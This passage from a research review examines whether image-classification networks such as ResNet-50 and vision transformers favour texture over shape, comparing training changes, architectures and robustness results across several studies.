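Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape labels and once with texture labels. They varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100% of each set to see which task the networks learned more easily.

The cleanest of the three image sets uses Navon figures. Each is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the cues differ only in scale and a perfect score is possible on both. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. The comparison is harder to interpret for the cue-conflict images, because nobody knows how well either cue can be recovered from them.

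BagNet-17, by contrast, learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and the cue-conflict images. So the size of a network's receptive fields affects which cue is easier to learn, but convolution alone doesn't make shape hard to learn.

In these experiments, only one cue predicted the label. Shape and texture both usually predict the label in ImageNet, so a network that could easily learn shape might still rely on texture.

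### Crops, colours, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues also changed ImageNet training in less drastic ways than repainting the images. Replacing random crops with centre crops raised shape bias in the networks discussed earlier and also in Inception-ResNet v2, where it rose from 23.1% to 27.9%. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.3% in Inception-ResNet v2 and from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50.

Of the researchers' changes to the pictures' appearance, random noise had the largest effect on its own, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Distorting the colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring raised it to 25.2%. Turning pictures on their side or upside down made no real difference. The effects added up when the researchers combined the changes, as shown in the table, where each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

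| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape matches | Texture matches | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
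| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Answers that matched the shape more than tripled, while the share that matched neither cue stayed near 40%. The higher score therefore reflects more shape answers, not only fewer texture answers.

All the changes together lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but colour distortion and blur together did not lower it. The largest single loss came with the larger crops. Some loss is expected if texture helps to classify ImageNet images, and Hermann and colleagues point out that the dataset's many dog breeds have similar shapes.

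In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got the highest scores by imitating how eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The training pictures start out blurred and nearly colourless and gradually become normal. To imitate a baby's poor sensitivity to contrast, a program splits each picture into waves of different widths and deletes the weak ones, which tends to remove texture and keep an object's large structure.

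On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90% in its strongest form. A milder form reached 70%, and accuracy went up slightly, from 63.0% to 65.0%. More shape bias therefore doesn't have to mean less accuracy, at least when the task doesn't include telling apart breeds of dog. (Lu and colleagues report the median over the 16 shape categories, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the others.)

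An intermediate version of the training produced a shape bias of about 85%. The contrast step alone produced 73%, and blur alone produced 41%. Shape bias was lower when the same degraded pictures came in random order. Eight other designs, including vision transformers, also became much more shape-biased with this training.

### Kayyam's case for design

In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kayyam argues that more data or augmentation will not fix texture bias. Each convolution processes a small neighbourhood, which favours fine local patterns over long-range structure. Pooling then discards the exact spatial relationships that define a global shape. Kayyam proposes designs that keep these relationships, such as networks with feedback connections or explicit representations of how parts form a whole.

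The paper's main experiment uses 28-by-28-pixel pictures of squares and circles. In the training set, every square is filled with stripes and every circle with dots, so shape or texture alone is enough to solve the task. Size and position vary at random. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 such pictures: a convolutional network, a sparse version that suppresses weaker activations, a small vision transformer, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers.

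All four networks were nearly perfect on new pictures with the usual pairing of shape and texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture, so their accuracy for shape fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse network relied more on shape, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

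This test covers a case the Navon experiment did not, in which both cues predict the label and the network can use either. It also avoids ImageNet's peculiarities and does not use style transfer.

### Do squares and circles tell us about ImageNet networks?

The MLP's result is a problem for Kayyam's conclusion, because the MLP also did better with texture than with shape even though it has no convolutions. The experiment therefore can't establish that convolutions cause this pattern. The MLP has no local receptive fields or pooling, and Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in such a network would have to come from the data.

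The pictures may favour texture. A circle as wide as a square covers about 79% of it, so the two shapes differ only at the corners, while the grating and the dots differ over the whole object. In similar experiments by Wolff and Wolff, the cue with more pixels tended to determine the classification. Pairing very different shapes with nearly identical textures would be a useful control. In Kayyam's texture-only test, the pattern also fills the entire picture, so it covers a larger area than in training.

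Training was also short, at about 200 updates (ten passes through 5,000 pictures in batches of 256), so the result may mainly show which cue a network learns first.

The experiment shows that a preference for texture can appear without photographs or aggressive cropping. But it is weak evidence about how much of the preference in ImageNet networks comes from their design, since those networks train for far longer on 1,000 classes, many of which have no single shape or texture.

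The pooling argument has more support from large networks, since shape was harder to read from ResNet-50's features after averaging. But the DINO-trained ResNet-50 also averages its features and did not group images by texture, so pooling is at most a contributing cause.

### Does new data change the mechanism or only the answers?

Kayyam responds to the augmentation results by arguing that augmentation changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the texture bias returns when the images change. Kayyam adds in the abstract, published as *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments of shape rather than the structure of the whole object.

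Results from stylized training give this reply some support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that stylized training raised shape bias about as much as masking the textured background of the test images did. A higher shape-bias score alone therefore doesn't show that a network has got better at recognising shape.

Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose contents are arranged to form a hidden object, such as a village laid out in the shape of a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3%. The second network's pooled features still grouped these pictures by scene.

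But in the same test, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the developmental method named 36.2% of the hidden shapes, and its pooled features formed groups by shape. It has the same convolutions and pooling. People find these shapes easily, so 36% may still be far from human performance, but the gain is hard to reconcile with the view that data can't change how a convolutional network handles shape. Even stylised training changes the features as well as the answers, since it raised the number of shape dimensions that Islam and colleagues found in the pooled features.

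Kirichenko and colleagues showed that texture bias returns when a network trained on both stylised and ordinary images is trained further on ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues measured a similar drop in shape bias, from 36.6% to 22.9%. Both sides can cite these results, because they show that the shape preference is fragile, as Kayyam says, but also that a change of data removed it.

### Other designs trained on ordinary photographs

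If convolution were the main cause of texture bias, replacing it should raise shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention, which, unlike convolution, computes its weights from the content of the image. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. Convolution itself is therefore not the main cause, but local processing in general could still be, because this attention covers only a 7 by 7 neighbourhood.

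Vision transformers are a better test of locality, because many of them let every image patch interact with every other from the first layer. Kim and colleagues measured six ImageNet-trained transformers on the cue-conflict images, with all 1,000 classes allowed.

| Network | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, for comparison | 19% |
| Swin-S and Swin-B (attention in shifting windows) | 21% and 24% |
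| ViT-S and ViT-B (global attention) | 27% and 34% |
| CMT-S and CMT-B (attention combined with convolution) | 32% and 33% |

All six favour texture. The transformers also trained with heavier augmentation than the ResNet-50, so even their modest lead may not come from design.

The evidence for feedback connections, one of Kayyam's proposals, is mixed. Hermann and colleagues tested three networks modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections, had a shape bias of 36.7%, and the simpler CORnet-Z had 14.9%. But CORnet-S, which is also recurrent and matches brain data best, had only 20.3%.

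The best evidence that design matters comes from comparing convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the size of a network's receptive field and its sensitivity to shape on their REFINED-BIAS test. Three of the 14 networks are BagNets, but without them the correlation is still about 0.87. Field size may not be the cause throughout the range, because networks with larger fields also tend to be deeper and more accurate, and beyond a certain size the field covers the whole image.

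Changing how a convolutional network is trained can alter the cues it relies on as much as switching to a transformer does. In Kim and colleagues' tests with the usual 16 categories, five training recipes that distort texture gave ResNet-50 a shape bias between 27% and 36%. Burgert and colleagues removed cues from photographs and found that a newer training recipe made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape.

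Models trained on images with text are closer to an even balance between shape and texture. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to three OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. For two of the three, the cue-conflict score did not differ significantly from 50%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides image classifiers' training, though it used its own small cue-conflict set. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves with or without their labels, lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do.

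*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* shows that a prompt can also push a vision-language model that answers in words towards shape or texture, but rarely overrides the model's default preference completely. Similarly, instructing people to name the texture lowered their shape bias only from 96% to about 70%.

### A network with a penalty for texture

Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, tried to build a shape preference into a ResNet-50. During training, each picture was left unchanged, blurred, speckled with noise or changed in colour. A small side network learned to predict from the late features which of these four treatments the picture had received, while training adjusted the convolutional layers to make that prediction fail. The idea was that features which don't reveal blur or noise would also carry less texture.

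The network also replaces the usual final classifier. It compares the features at each position with five learned examples, or prototypes, per class, and averages only the best-matching half of the positions. This should reduce the advantage of a texture that fills the background.

The researchers trained it on ten of the 16 categories and tested it on the 450 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belong to those ten. The shape bias in the table is calculated from the shape and texture match rates.

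| Network | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 26% |
| With the penalty only | 19.1% | 48.2% | 28% |
| With prototypes only | 16.2% | 62.8% | 21% |
| With both | 29.8% | 29.7% | 50% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 33.8% | 39.8% | 46% |

The full network has no preference between the cues, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs is only 0.9 points lower than the baseline's. But texture matches fell by 25 points and shape matches rose by only 11, so the share of answers that matched neither cue grew from 26% to 40%.

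The gain can't be credited to design alone. The penalty uses blur, noise and colour changes, and the same kinds of alteration raised shape bias in ordinary training. The prototype-only version is a checkpoint from before the researchers unfroze the convolutional layers, so it also missed 30 more passes of training. A fairer control would train the whole network on the altered pictures without the penalty.

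### Is shape bias what makes stylised training robust?

Geirhos and colleagues found that stylised training helped ResNet-50 classify many kinds of distorted image, and suggested that its shape-based features were the reason. This explanation doesn't fit well with their own results on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The table lists these results alongside the shape biases that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for the same four kinds of training.

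| Training images | Shape bias | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 81.4% | 77.3 |
| Both | 34.7% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 20.5% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias is no more robust than the ordinary one, partly because it is less accurate to begin with. The network in the last row is more robust than the ordinary one, although its shape bias is no higher. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) systematically tested the link between shape bias and robustness and concluded that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Stylised pictures seem to help because they are a strong form of augmentation, which encourages robust features whether or not those features describe shape.
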